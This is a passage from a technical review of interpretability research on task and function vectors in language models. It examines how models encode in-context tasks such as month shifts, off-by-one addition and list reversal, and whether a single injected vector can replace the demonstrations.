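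They attribute the failures to a lack of variety in the demonstrations. That is plausible, but all four failing sets were also runs of consecutive months, while the nine-month set was not, so it is hard to tell which of the two caused the failures. Testing demonstrations from months that are spread out, such as January, April, July and October, would help separate the two explanations.

Even the best vectors here are mediocre. Their margin of +0.35 means that at most 67.5 percent of answers were correct, and fewer if the model sometimes gave a month that was neither correct nor a neighbour. Task vectors of the kind that Hendel and colleagues use did worse, with a negative margin in every set, including the one with all twelve months.

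It would be a mistake to generalize much from this experiment, because it covers one model and one family of tasks, and only one of its two extraction methods worked at all. The choice of heads may also explain the poor result. In the table for adding constants, the same model, Llama 3.2 3B, reaches 10 percent with heads chosen as in Todd and colleagues and 75 percent with better-chosen ones. The month vectors seem to have lost most of the information about k, since between 80 and 95 percent of each one was a component common to all twelve shifts, and k added only a small correction. Someone would need to repeat the month experiment with optimized heads to find out whether that information was there to extract.

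Other studies can't identify the function a vector carries from a gain in accuracy alone. It helps to name the most likely alternative in advance, such as "next item" for a shift or "guess a number word" for counting, and to count how often the model's answers fit that alternative instead.

### How Llama adds months

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B does not represent "shift by k" months as a rotation around a circle, even though months repeat every twelve. They asked the model direct questions without demonstrations, such as what month is six months after August. It answered 82 percent correctly for shifts of up to twelve months.

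To find the month six months after August, the model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. The addition happens at the last token of the prompt, in layer 18 of 32. Just before that layer's perceptron, the starting month and the number of months to add are still separate at that token. When Feucht and colleagues replaced either one with its value from another prompt, the model gave the matching answer more than 95 percent of the time. After the perceptron, the sum is present and the two inputs are no longer cleanly separable.

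To test the idea of a shared sum, they patched between questions about months and ordinary addition prompts. When they patched the sum from "6+8=" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". When they patched the sum from "six months after August" into an addition prompt, the model answered 14 or, oddly, sometimes 114. This worked even for many questions that the model got wrong. Asked for twenty months after October, it often computed 30 correctly but failed to convert it into a month.

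The same few components add months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2 percent of that layer's perceptron, and switching them off reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95 to 24 percent. These neurons work with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers but not a cycle of twelve. Hu and colleagues found similar periods for k in the attention heads.

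If Llama 3.2 3B works the same way, this would also explain why the twelve shift vectors in the month experiment did not form the expected ring. A model that adds first and then converts the sum to a month would not need a ring of shifts, because adding 0 and adding 12 give different sums even though they lead to the same month.

It may also help explain why the task vectors failed on months. By layer 18, the last position holds both the shift and the starting month. A task vector taken there would carry the month from its dummy query and overwrite the real one, while a task vector taken much earlier might not contain the shift yet. In Llama 3.1 8B, the shift reaches the last position at around layer 15, so overwriting may work in only a narrow range of layers. This is a guess, because Feucht and colleagues studied a different model and stated the shift in words, so the model never had to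 infer it from examples.

### Off-by-one addition

In off-by-one addition, every answer is one too high: 1+1=3, 2+2=5, and so 3+3=7. The model must add the two numbers in the query, then apply a correction it can learn only from the demonstrations. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) found that all six models tested could learn this to some degree, and that the strongest were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations.

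They traced the correction through Gemma 2 9B by replacing parts of its computation with the corresponding parts from a run on normal addition, and checking whether the answer went back from 7 to 6. On their account, the model computes the normal answer to each demonstration before it reads the given one. When the given answer differs, one group of heads detects the mismatch at that token. At the final equals sign, a second group attends to the answers in the demonstrations and carries the correction to that position. A third group, in the last two layers, appears to assemble the final answer.

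The second group, which has six main heads, matters most here. When Ye and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with those from normal addition, accuracy on the off-by-one task fell from 86 percent to zero, and the model did normal addition perfectly instead. Doing the same to six random heads made little difference.

The "+1" is split across several heads. To isolate each head's contribution, Ye and colleagues added its output to a prompt such as "2=2, 3=", where the model would normally repeat the number. One head makes the number after the input more likely, another makes the input itself less likely, a third makes the number before the input less likely, and a fourth makes all larger digits more likely. Together, the outputs of nine heads (the six and three weaker ones) produce the effect of adding one. The individual outputs also change with the size of the correction, which Ye and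 colleagues varied from −2 to 2, so they also carry that parameter.

That sum of nine outputs is effectively a function vector, but the usual method would probably not find it. In Llama 2 7B, where Ye and colleagues compared the two sets of heads, those that carry the correction are in layers 29 to 31, at the end of the model, while those that Todd and colleagues selected all come before layer 20. This difference makes sense because when the rule is "add k to this number", k has to be in place before the addition, whereas an off-by-one correction applies to a sum that the model must compute first. Function vectors are usually injected a third of the way through the layers, long before the model has computed that sum.

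Ye and colleagues measured how the combined outputs change which single digits the model is likely to produce. They did not test whether one vector restores off-by-one addition in a prompt with no demonstrations, so their results are good evidence about the component outputs but weaker evidence about the vector.

### Which rules has one vector carried?

In most of these experiments, the rule acts on one number or month in the query. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (Xiong, Cai and colleagues, 2024) includes an early attempt with two operands. Llama 3 8B received queries of the form "a@b=", with demonstrations that copied the first number, copied the second, or added the two. Task vectors from layer 14 formed separate groups for the three rules, and prompts that mixed demonstrations of different rules produced vectors between those groups.

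The separation is weaker evidence than it looks, because the plot's axes were chosen to separate the groups. When they patched in blends of the two copying vectors, the model gave some probability to both numbers, but they reported no such test for the addition vector. Their result therefore suggests that the vector encodes which operation the demonstrations show, but leaves open whether it can make the model add.

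It is harder to judge whether a vector carries a conditional rule. Base-8 addition, for example, can be done as ordinary addition with a correction only when the last digits sum to eight or more, so that 25+16 gives 43 instead of 41. Ye and colleagues found that even with 32 demonstrations, Gemma 2 9B made the right correction in only about 15 percent of the cases that needed one, so there is little correct performance for a vector to restore.

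The best-supported case is therefore adding a constant from 1 to 30 to a single number. In three Llama models, one vector carries both the operation and the parameter if it includes the right heads, which shows that a vector can hold an arithmetic parameter. Month shifts work only partly, and only with varied demonstrations. For off-by-one addition, the components exist, but nobody in these studies combined them and scored the answers. There is no demonstrated success for adding two operands or working in base 8.

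## Is the vector badly made, or can no single vector do the job?

The function vector for adding a constant mostly failed with one choice of attention heads and worked well with another. Someone who had tried only the first choice might have wrongly concluded that a single vector cannot carry the rule. "The task vector fails" can mean at least three different things.

A single task vector may fail because noise obscures the information it contains. It may include leftovers from a particular prompt, or it may be inserted at the wrong layer or strength. Another possibility is that the model never gathers the information at the token the vector comes from. With demonstrations in the prompt, the model may do the task by drawing on them from several positions and layers, so that no one position ever holds all the information. The strongest claim is that no single vector inserted at that layer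 and token position could make the model do the task, however the vector was obtained.

If noise is the problem, a cleaner vector made from the same activations should work. If the model never gathers the necessary information in those activations, even the best vector made from them will fail, but a vector from another source, such as one trained directly on correct answers, might work. If the trained vector works, that refutes the claim that no single vector can do the job. If it fails, the question remains open, because training may have missed a vector that works.

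### Errors in making and inserting the vector

It is easy to choose a poor layer for a task vector. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) tried every layer of Llama 3.1 8B and found that the accuracy of extracted vectors dropped severely beyond a certain depth. But searching for the best layer is a fairly easy way to rule out this problem, and the failures on counting, Reverse and Deduplicate remained after such a search.

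Searching over layers cannot remove every limit, though. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026) point out in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos* that a vector added at an intermediate layer cannot act through the layers before it. A vector at the last token also cannot change how the model processes the query, because the query's tokens come earlier and cannot attend to it. In a few-shot prompt, those tokens can attend to the demonstrations in every layer. If counting colours depends on marking each word of the query as a colour or not, and the model does this only when the demonstrations prompt it to, a vector at the last token cannot trigger the marking.

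Li and colleagues suggest that overwriting may also cause errors by destroying task information that earlier layers had placed at that position. Adding a vector preserves this information, so they also tried function vectors, which are added. They chose the heads separately for each task, using 16 to 80 depending on the model, and again searched for the best layer. Qwen3 still did poorly on the hard tasks. Since a function vector also averages over many prompts, neither overwriting nor the noise of a single prompt is likely to fully explain the failures in Qwen3. A poor choice of heads still could, as it did when the task was to add a constant.

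Some papers describe a method as adding when it amounts to overwriting. Yang and colleagues define their extracted task vector as the state from a few-shot prompt minus the state from the bare prompt, and then add it to the bare prompt. The two bare-prompt terms cancel:

h(bare) + [h(few-shot) − h(bare)] = h(few-shot)

The model therefore continues from exactly the state that Hendel and colleagues would have patched in.

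Whether an injected vector works can depend on its strength. Li and colleagues could not get function vectors to work at all in Gemma 3, even on easy tasks, so that failure is not evidence about counting. They suspect that the residual stream in Gemma 3 grows so large in later layers that an ordinary function vector is too small to have an effect unless it is scaled up.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, measured how large an effective vector can be on two easy tasks, past-tense verbs in a Qwen model and English-to-Spanish translation in a Llama model. They started from prompts with shuffled answers and measured how much each intervention made the model favour the right answer. For reference, they replaced the last token's state in the chosen layer and all later ones with the states from an intact prompt. Replacing it in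 the chosen layer alone produced less than 2 percent of that effect. Adding a function vector at the same layer produced 54 percent in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama, but the vector was 77 and 26 times as large, respectively, as the typical difference between the intact and shuffled states. Scaled down to a natural size, it had very little effect.

So a faithful copy of the model's own state can fail at a site where an unnaturally large vector succeeds. The layers were early, chosen because the function vector worked well there, and the model may not yet have moved the task information from the intact prompt to the last token. The misleading demonstrations also stayed in the prompt, where later layers could attend to them. Hendel and colleagues avoided both problems, so this result doesn't contradict theirs, but it does show that a failed copy is poor evidence that no vector can work at a site.

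Nadaf tried multipliers from 0.5 to 5 and kept the best result over all multipliers and layers, but word reversal still went poorly. Nadaf's vector is the average change that demonstrations produce, so the largest multiplier gives about five times that change, far less than the 26 or 77 times in Shih and colleagues' experiments. The comparison is loose, because Nadaf started from bare prompts and Shih and colleagues from shuffled ones, but stronger vectors would be worth trying. That test would need a control, because several other structured directions of the same size also worked in Shih and colleagues' Qwen experiment, so success with a huge vector may depend little on its exact content.

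Scoring can make a vector look worse than it is. Li and colleagues counted an answer as correct only if it matched the expected string exactly. They note that this underestimates accuracy on translation and antonyms, where several answers may be acceptable, although it applies equally to the few-shot runs. On counting, exact matching might penalize the patched model more. The expected answers are words such as "two", so a patched model that wrote "2" would get no credit, whereas the demonstrations in a few-shot run show the model which form to use. Checking the wrong answers would settle this. Word reversal failed even under lenient scoring, in which Nadaf accepted any output that contained the right answer.

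### Readable but not usable

If the model never gathered the task at the last token, we might expect no trace of it there. Li and colleagues looked for traces by training linear decoders, simple classifiers that predict from an activation which task the prompt demonstrates. They trained a separate decoder for each layer and token position, on 100 activations per task, and tested it on a held-out quarter.

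After one complete demonstration, the decoders could identify the task almost perfectly from every formatting token tested, including the "Q", the colon after it, the line break and the "A". Guessing among the 14 tasks would be right about 7 percent of the time. But when Li and colleagues copied the activations of those tokens into the matching places in a bare prompt, accuracy on most tasks stayed near zero. Only the last colon before the answer reliably transferred the task. Li and colleagues attributed the few partial successes at other tokens mostly to tasks where the answer sometimes begins with the same token as the query.

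The decoders may rely partly on superficial differences between prompts. A prompt full of countries and capitals has a different vocabulary from one full of antonyms, whatever the rule. To check this, the test was repeated on nine list tasks that share a vocabulary, and accuracy remained high. Even then, a decoder could tell some tasks apart by the number of words, because one task reverses three words and another reverses five.

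List tasks did differ from the others in a more demanding test. Li and colleagues trained a decoder on the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, using only formatting tokens that do not transfer the task, then applied it to the last colon, which does transfer it.

| What the decoder could use at the last colon | List operations | Other tasks |
|---|---|---|
| The full activation | 75% | 100% |
| The full activation, after training without the colon that follows "Q" | 81% | 100% |
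| Only the 20 directions in which the last colon's activations vary most | 35% | 99–100% |

Guessing would score about 3 percent across all tasks, or 6 percent within the list operations. For most tasks, then, the model represents the task in much the same way at tokens that do not transfer it as at the token that does. For list operations the match is weaker, and more of the signal that identifies the task lies outside the main directions of variation at the last colon.

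How well the decoder recognizes a task is a poor guide to whether the task's vector will work, so recognition alone doesn't explain why vectors fail on algorithmic tasks. The decoder generalized perfectly to every task with a single output, including counting, but counting vectors transfer badly. It recognized short-list reversal less reliably, yet those vectors transferred at least in part.

A signal is readable if some classifier can use it to tell tasks apart, but it is usable only if the model's later layers, whose weights are fixed, respond to it by doing the task. Picking one task out of 14 also takes less than four bits of information, so a classifier may recognise from a vector that a prompt is about counting colours even if the vector lacks what the later layers need to do the counting.

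Where the activation is inserted also matters. Copying the activation at the colon after "Q" to the same position in a bare prompt does not transfer the task, but Li and colleagues found that copying it to the last colon partly restores some tasks. The activation must therefore contain usable information that the model does not use at the original position.

Shih and colleagues fine-tuned models to follow a sequence of moves and write down the current state after each one. A linear decoder could read the state from the written token in every version of the model, so decoding did not show which versions used the state to compute the next one. For stronger evidence, they edited a small part of that token's activation to represent a different state, without changing the visible text. In 80 percent of cases for one set of rules and 91 percent for another, a Qwen model then gave the state that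 the next move would produce from the edited state, compared with about 2 percent after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the answer changed to match. An activation edit can therefore affect a step-by-step computation, although the edit supplied only one intermediate value and the model already knew the procedure.

A vector can also work when a decoder finds nothing. Nadaf tested whether the correct answer was readable before any intervention, using the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to an intermediate activation. In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the function vector succeeded although the lens could not find the answer at any layer. A more flexible decoder found it in five of those ten. The lens succeeded and the vector failed in only three combinations. The threshold for success was low, at 10 percent accuracy for each method.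 Neither kind of decoding can replace an intervention, whether it looks for the answer, as Nadaf did, or for the task, as Li and colleagues did.

For counting, the decoding results show that the task's identity reaches the last token, but not whether the information the model needs to count also reaches that token.

### Vectors trained by gradient descent

Yang and colleagues skipped extraction altogether. They added a vector θ to the residual stream at one position, kept the model's weights fixed, and adjusted θ by gradient descent to minimize

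−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is a query without demonstrations and y is its correct answer. When an answer has several tokens, they average the log-probabilities. For the antonym task, they trained on 240 examples, used another 160 to decide when to stop, and tested on 400 more. The model's demonstrations play no part in this, so the result does not depend on what the model gathers at any token.

The seven tasks tested on Llama 3.1 8B were naming capital cities, giving a word's first letter in uppercase, finding antonyms, and four kinds of text classification. Average few-shot accuracy was slightly below 80 percent.

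| Where the vectors go in | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token, middle layer | 38% | 37% | 83% |
| Fourth token, middle layer | 2% | 3% | 78% |
| Last five tokens, middle layer | 18% | 32% | 86% |
| Last token, every fourth layer | 19% | 6% | 82% |
| Last five tokens, every fourth layer | 18% | 0.4% | 51% |
| Last token, middle layer, with eight demonstrations | 56% | 75% | 85% |

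In the first row, all three methods put one vector at the same site and the trained vector did best, so the extracted vectors failed on these tasks because of how they were made. Using the middle layer instead of searching for the best one slightly disadvantages the extracted vectors, but the trained vector was ahead at every layer. Using more sites hardly helped, and using many at once made results worse, which Yang and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the simplest tasks.

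However, the tasks need little computation, and much of what the vectors encode may be the set of permitted answers. When Yang and colleagues applied a vector trained on one true-or-false task to another, it scored 46 percent, no better than guessing between two labels. On five unrelated tasks it scored close to zero. As on ANLI, supplying the labels alone can raise accuracy substantially.

Their one test with long answers used questions that offer a choice between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. They trained a vector to make the model choose the immediate reward, and ChatGPT-5 rated the answers. The trained vector beat both kinds of extracted vector and the demonstrations. The answer runs to several tokens, but the model only has to keep one preference throughout, so the task is closer to capitalizing a sequence than to reversing one.

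Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, used a more restricted method that trains only one weight per attention head, or 448 weights in GPT-J. They first averaged each head's output over prompts that demonstrate the task. They then trained the weights on prompts with shuffled answers, adding the weighted sum of each layer's heads to that layer. This produces 28 vectors, one per layer, so it does not test a single site, although they describe the result as a single task vector.

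On bare prompts, this method beat every extracted vector in 14 of 15 language tasks, all with one-token answers. For antonyms it reached 54 percent, compared with 30 percent for a task vector and 35 percent for a function vector. But it reached only 16 percent on naming an athlete's sport, compared with 86 percent for five demonstrations in the prompt. Training can evidently fail even on an easy task that isn't algorithmic, perhaps in this case because the training prompts were not the bare ones used in the test. Without a control task, a failure on sorting would therefore be weak evidence that no single vector can sort.

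Saglam and colleagues also tested numerical functions, including linear ones and small neural networks, on a tiny model trained for that purpose. The model's predictions got worse on prompts longer than any in its training data, and the learned vectors reversed most of this decline. The demonstrations remained in the prompt, so the experiment shows that the vectors can restore the model's use of demonstrations, not that they can replace them.

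Ding and colleagues came closest to testing trained vectors on algorithmic tasks. They trained two vectors and added them to the model's input embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. They added one to the last token and the tokens that introduce the answer, and the other to the rest of the prompt. On the 18 tasks of Hendel and colleagues, which include the six simple letter and list tasks, this method did better than giving the model 15 demonstrations. But single extracted vectors already handle most of those six, and the method changes how the model processes the query as well as the final token.

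Limited capacity is probably not why a single vector fails. *Harnessing the Latent Space* (2026) reports that large models reproduced at least 99 percent of the tokens in a text when given a steering vector trained for that text. They also reproduced random token sequences well, though natural text was easier and longer sequences were harder. A single vector can therefore specify a long output exactly. But in reversal the output must change with the query, so storing one fixed answer doesn't help.

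### Comparing whole output distributions

A trained vector can beat the demonstrations, as it did for Yang and colleagues, which raises the question of what a good task vector should do. If the aim is to stand in for the demonstrations, it should also reproduce their effect on the answers the model gets wrong. Kwon, Choi and Sohn (2026), in *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose to measure this with

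d = average over queries x of KL( P(few-shot) ‖ P(vector) )

Each P is the model's probability distribution over possible answers to x. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as the second becomes a worse approximation of the first. The measure requires only the model's own few-shot predictions, not correct answers.

They compared four extraction methods on four classification benchmarks and two models, with 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than 0.6 in size. That is reasonable support for classification. (The method they then built to reduce the divergence computes a new vector for each query, so it is not a test of a single fixed one.)

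The divergence could help with counting, because accuracy depends only on the model's top answer. Suppose the right answer is "two", and with demonstrations the model gives it a probability of 80 percent and gives "one" and "three" 10 percent each. With one vector, the model gives "one" 45 percent, "two" 40 percent and "three" 15 percent. With another, the probabilities are 90, 5 and 5 percent, in the same order. The model answers "one" in both cases, so both vectors score zero on accuracy, but the divergence is 0.36 for the first and 2.07 for the second.

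Kwon and colleagues' measure would need some changes to be used here. It considers only the permitted labels and rescales their probabilities to add up to one, so a vector could score well even if it left the model almost certain to write something other than a number. The measure also covers only the next token, so for a reversed list one would have to compare the distributions at each position in the answer.

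### The missing test on reversal, sorting and counting

Nobody seems to have published a test of a trained single vector on reversal, sorting or counting. Xiong and colleagues tested Reverse and Deduplicate, but their fixed vectors were all extracted rather than trained, and the trained methods they compared against adjust to each input. The best evidence on an algorithmic rule still comes from Hu and colleagues' work on adding constants, where the information was present at the last token but the usual method missed it. It is unknown whether the same is true of the failed month-shift vectors.

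Qwen3 8B would suit this experiment because, given demonstrations, it can already do Uppercase and mostly do Reverse. One could train a vector for each task at every layer and test it on new sequences. If training succeeded on Uppercase but repeatedly failed on Reverse, that would be good evidence, though not proof, that no single vector at the last token can make this model reverse a sequence.

If the vector for Reverse worked, the next step would be to train one with Hu and colleagues' restriction, which allows only weighted sums of head outputs from few-shot prompts. If the restricted vector also worked, the earlier vectors were badly made. If only the unrestricted vector worked, the model probably does not gather the information needed for the task at the last token when given demonstrations.

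Such a test would have to guard against teaching the model the task, because hundreds of correct answers provide more information than eight demonstrations. On a sentiment benchmark, Yang and colleagues found that their trained vector did slightly better than a small version of LoRA, a standard fine-tuning method. If the model reversed far more sequences correctly with a trained vector than with the demonstrations, that would show that a single vector can make it perform the task, but the vector would be doing more than replacing the demonstrations.

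## Does the model need to keep reading the demonstrations while it answers?

A model with demonstrations in its prompt can use them at every token it processes, including the tokens of its own answer. A task vector replaces this repeated access with a single insertion at one token. If the model needs information from the demonstrations at several points to reverse a list, a single vector may fail however well the experimenter made it.

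### What a patched run loses

Li and colleagues asked models to reverse the list "donut, sad, who". In a few-shot run, the words of the query and the colon after "A" can all attend to the demonstrations in every layer. The model predicts "who" from that colon, appends it to the text, and passes it through all the layers to predict what comes next. This new token can also attend to the demonstrations, as can every later token until the model has written "donut".

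A patched run has no demonstrations, only a vector at the final colon after some layer L.

| Token | Few-shot run | Patched run |
|---|---|---|
| "donut", "sad" and "who" in the query | Can attend to the demonstrations in every layer | Come before the colon, so they cannot attend to it |
| Final colon, which predicts "who" | Can attend to the demonstrations in every layer | Holds the task vector after layer L |
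| "who", "sad" and the commas in the answer | Can attend to the demonstrations in every layer | Can get the task from the colon, but only in the layers above L |

The patched model therefore has to fetch the task again for each new word.

This loss could matter for two reasons. The information a token takes from the demonstrations might depend on the query and on how much of the answer the model has written, so the model would have to reread the demonstrations for each answer. Or the tokens might need much the same information for every query, and the patched run supplies it in too few places. In that case, an experimenter could compute the information once, store it, and supply it wherever the model needs it, with no demonstrations in the prompt.

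Li and colleagues' suggestion that counting needs state tracking is compatible with both. They add that such a computation may depend on information spread over several tokens and layers, so restoring it may require interventions in several layers. They did not trace how the models count or try such an intervention, so this is a conjecture. They did find that accuracy with a patched vector often fell from one output word to the next, even on queries that the model answered perfectly with eight demonstrations.

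### Splitting the output of an attention head

Xiong and colleagues designed the Task Operator partly to avoid processing demonstrations for every query, but it is also a good test of whether the model needs to keep reading them while it answers. The method first splits the information an attention head receives into two parts, what comes from the demonstrations and what comes from everything else.

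At a given token, a head computes a score sᵢ for each token i that it can attend to. It turns the scores into weights αᵢ that add up to one, and uses them to mix the value vectors vᵢ, which contain what the head can take from each token:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Z

u = Σ αᵢvᵢ

Z is the sum of exp(sᵢ) over all these tokens, and u is the head's output. Let Z′ be the part of the sum that comes from tokens outside the demonstrations. If the experimenter hid the demonstrations from this head and left its scores alone, the weights on the remaining tokens would be exp(sᵢ)/Z′, and the head would return a different mixture, u′. Bringing the demonstrations back multiplies each of those weights by Z′/Z and adds whatever the head takes from the demonstrations. Therefore

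u = w·u′ + b

where w = Z′/Z, and b is the sum of αᵢvᵢ over the demonstration tokens alone. In words, w is the share of attention left for the rest of the prompt, and b is what the head retrieves from the demonstrations.

Suppose a head puts 60 percent of its attention on the demonstrations, 30 percent on "who" and 10 percent on "sad". Then w is 0.4. With the demonstrations hidden, the head would put 75 percent on "who" and 25 percent on "sad", and multiplying these by 0.4 gives back the original 30 and 10 percent.

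The equation only rearranges the attention formula, so it holds for any head and any prompt, and it can't by itself explain in-context learning. In a real few-shot run, both w and b can change with the query because the attention scores depend on it. The experiment holds both fixed across queries to see what happens.

### Replaying a fixed average

Xiong and colleagues ran each model on prompts with eight demonstrations and up to 32 different queries, without giving it the correct answers. They recorded w and b for every head and averaged them over the queries. Each template token, such as "Input" or "Output", had its own averages. All the letters of the query shared one set of averages, regardless of position, and all the generated tokens shared another.

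They then gave the model new queries with no demonstrations. At each token of the query and of the answer as the model generated it, they multiplied every head's output by the stored w and added the stored b. The result still depends on the query, because the heads' own outputs do, but the demonstrations contribute the same w and b every time.

With the exact w and b for the query, the replay would essentially reproduce the few-shot run, because the query's tokens enter the first layer in the same state either way and each corrected layer would then give the next one the same input. Any loss must therefore come from using averages, so the replay is a fairly clean test of whether the model needs to read the demonstrations afresh.

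But it is a much larger intervention than a task vector. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has 1,024 heads with 128 dimensions each, one set of averages contains about 132,000 numbers, and the operator needs a set for each template token, one for the query and one for the answer. A task vector for the same model has 4,096 numbers.

Xiong and colleagues also measured how much w and b vary between queries. At 81 percent of the combinations of layer, token and head, the standard deviation of w was less than a tenth of its mean. At 92 percent, the b vectors from different queries had an average cosine similarity above 0.9. These percentages are averages over four models and three tasks, and Reverse was the most stable task in every model. That suggests the models retrieve much the same information from the demonstrations whichever letters they have to reverse. But most of these combinations hardly affect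 the answer, and small differences between similar vectors may matter, so accuracy in the replay is much better evidence.

### Most of reversal comes back

The table shows accuracy on Reverse and Deduplicate, where zero-shot accuracy is zero in all four models and fixed vectors mostly fail.

| Model | Reverse, few-shot | Reverse, operator | Deduplicate, few-shot | Deduplicate, operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
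| Qwen3 4B | 43.8% | 39.1% | 24.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3 8B | 67.2% | 60.2% | 76.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 21.9% | 31.3% | 33.6% | 24.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.4% | 51.6% | 37.5% | 28.1% |

On Reverse, recovery is about 90 percent in the Qwen models and above 100 percent in the Llama models. This seems inconsistent with the claim that the model has to reread the demonstrations for each answer. To reverse a sequence, the model has to look at the query and at what it has written so far, but it can do that without any demonstrations in the prompt. The demonstrations seem to contribute something close to a constant.

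The constant also appears to be much the same for every letter of the answer, so the model evidently doesn't need different instructions from the demonstrations for different letters. Xiong and colleagues gave each of the first 12 tokens in the query and in the answer its own averages, enough to cover every position in these sequences. Accuracy on Reverse fell by 2 to 10 points in all four models, probably because this meant estimating many more values from the same data.

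The operator doesn't reproduce the few-shot run exactly, though. In Llama 3.2 3B it reverses 40 of the 128 sequences correctly and the few-shot run reverses 28, so the operator must succeed on at least 12 sequences where the few-shot run fails. Averaging may remove some of the noise that a particular query introduces. Xiong and colleagues say the operator closely mimics the model's behaviour, but similar accuracies are limited evidence for that, and the paper doesn't report how often the two runs give the same answer to the same query.

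### Which tokens need the information

Xiong and colleagues tested where the operator has to act by switching it off for some kinds of token in Qwen3 4B. The model then processed those tokens as it would in a bare prompt, except that they could still attend to tokens where the operator was on.

| Tokens with the operator | Uppercase | Reverse | Deduplicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template, query and answer | 100% | 39.1% | 17.2% |
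| Template and query | 100% | 18.0% | 2.3% |
| Template and answer | 100% | 8.6% | 10.9% |
| Template only | 100% | 7.8% | 9.4% |

Capitalizing letters requires the operator only on the template, while reversing them also requires it on the query and the answer. Applying it to the answer tokens as well as the template raises the number of correct reversals from 10 to 11 out of 128. Adding the query tokens instead raises it to 23, and adding both raises it to 50, a larger gain than the two separate gains combined. The demonstrations may change how the model processes the query's letters, in a way that helps only if the answer tokens then use the result. This is a guess about the mechanism, because the experiment shows only where the model needs the averages.

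The template row is the closest to a task vector, since the template includes the last token before the answer. It gives the model more than a task vector would, because the operator acts on every template token in every layer, but recovery on Reverse is only 18 percent. So for reversal, acting in more layers does not make up for leaving out the query and the answer. This is good evidence that task information must reach many positions, although it comes from one model, and a trained vector at the last token might do better than these averages.

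Xiong and colleagues mapped in more detail where the operator matters in Llama 3.1 8B by switching it off at one layer and one token at a time. They measured how much of its benefit disappeared, where the benefit is the increase in the probability of the answer that the model had given with demonstrations. For Uppercase, the important places were mostly template tokens in certain layers. For Reverse, they were spread over the template and the query, with some on the answer. For Deduplicate, they were mainly the answer tokens in the middle layers. The maps agree with what they found by switching off whole groups of tokens in Qwen3 4B, so the pattern is unlikely to be specific to one model.

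Keeping the operator at only the most important 20 percent of places gave nearly full accuracy on Uppercase and Reverse, but keeping only the top 1 percent brought accuracy close to zero on almost every task and model. A local intervention can still work, since a task vector inserted at a single place handles Uppercase well. The task vector replaces everything that has built up at that token, whereas switching on one place in the operator changes the output of attention in one layer.

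For tasks with short answers, intervening at one token can often be enough if the intervention acts in all layers. Park and Rhee (2025), in *Soft Injection of Task Embeddings Outperforms Prompt-Based In-Context Learning*, stored the average output of every head at the last token of few-shot prompts. They then mixed these averages into the heads' outputs at the last token only of a prompt without demonstrations, using a trained mixing weight for each head. Across 57 tasks, most with short answers, this beat ten demonstrations by 10 to 14 points on average in each of 12 models. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B picked the middle one of five words correctly 90 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent with ten demonstrations and 8 percent with a function vector.

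Their single-task scores also give some evidence about sorting. In Llama 3.1 8B, a function vector picks the alphabetically first of three words 43 percent of the time, and ten demonstrations do so 42 percent of the time. With five words, the vector scores 31 percent and the demonstrations 19 percent. The vector does at least as well as the demonstrations, but they hardly beat guessing, so there is little performance for the vector to restore. The trained method reaches 91 percent with five words and, strangely, only 57 percent with three, which should be easier. The five-word lists may contain some shortcut that training can pick up.

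On longer answers, acting only at the last token of the prompt sometimes works much less well than giving the model demonstrations. In *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples*, Woo, Shin and Hwang (2026) compared Park and Rhee's last-token method with their own, which changes the attention outputs at every token of the query and the answer. On maths word problems, Llama 3.2 3B scored 51 percent without demonstrations, 69 percent with the last-token method, 70 percent with the every-token method, and 70 percent with demonstrations. On a Korean translation benchmark, however, an automatic quality score rose from 47 without demonstrations to only 57 with the last-token method, compared with 76 with the every-token method and 79 with demonstrations. The methods also differ in other ways, so the number of positions may not explain the whole gap, but the result fits with what happens on Reverse.

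### Scaling and bias

Every head in the Task Operator has a scaling factor w and an added vector b. Xiong and colleagues tested w and b separately on Qwen3 4B, refitting each to compensate for the other's absence and applying it only to the template tokens. Each alone scored zero on Uppercase, Reverse and Deduplicate, although the two together scored 100 percent on Uppercase.

Scaling alone fails, unsurprisingly, because it can turn a head's output up or down but adds nothing from the demonstrations. The added vector's score of zero is more puzzling, because a single task vector gets 92 percent on Uppercase in the same model. The failure must have something to do with adding vectors to every head in every layer while leaving the original outputs at full strength. In a few-shot run, the more a head takes from the demonstrations, the less it takes from the query. Without w, this reduction happens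 only on average, so errors could build up from layer to layer.

Xiong and colleagues conclude that the additive part is insufficient on its own. That is true of their operator but not of added vectors in general, since function vectors are also additive and do well on Uppercase in that model. Xiong and colleagues did not repeat the test on query and answer tokens, where most of the recovery on Reverse comes from, so we don't know whether reversal needs the scaling there or only a suitable vector at each position.

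Woo and colleagues got a different result with a similar method. They fitted a matrix and an added vector for each layer to predict how demonstrations would change the attention output. On 12 classification benchmarks, Llama 3.2 3B averaged 73.5 percent without demonstrations, 72.8 percent with the added vector alone, 80.6 percent with the matrix alone and 80.7 percent with both. Multiplication seems to be enough here because a full matrix can do much more than one scaling factor per head. It can turn a head's output into something new and change it differently at each token.

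That flexibility limits what Woo and colleagues' results can show about whether the model needs to keep reading the demonstrations. Their matrix could partly imitate how retrieval from the demonstrations varies with the query. The Task Operator is much less likely to do this, because b is fixed and w only scales what the head would have returned anyway.

### Vectors that change with the query

If each query needed different information from the demonstrations, methods that produce a new intervention for each query should do better. Xiong and colleagues compared the Task Operator with two such methods, both of which require training.

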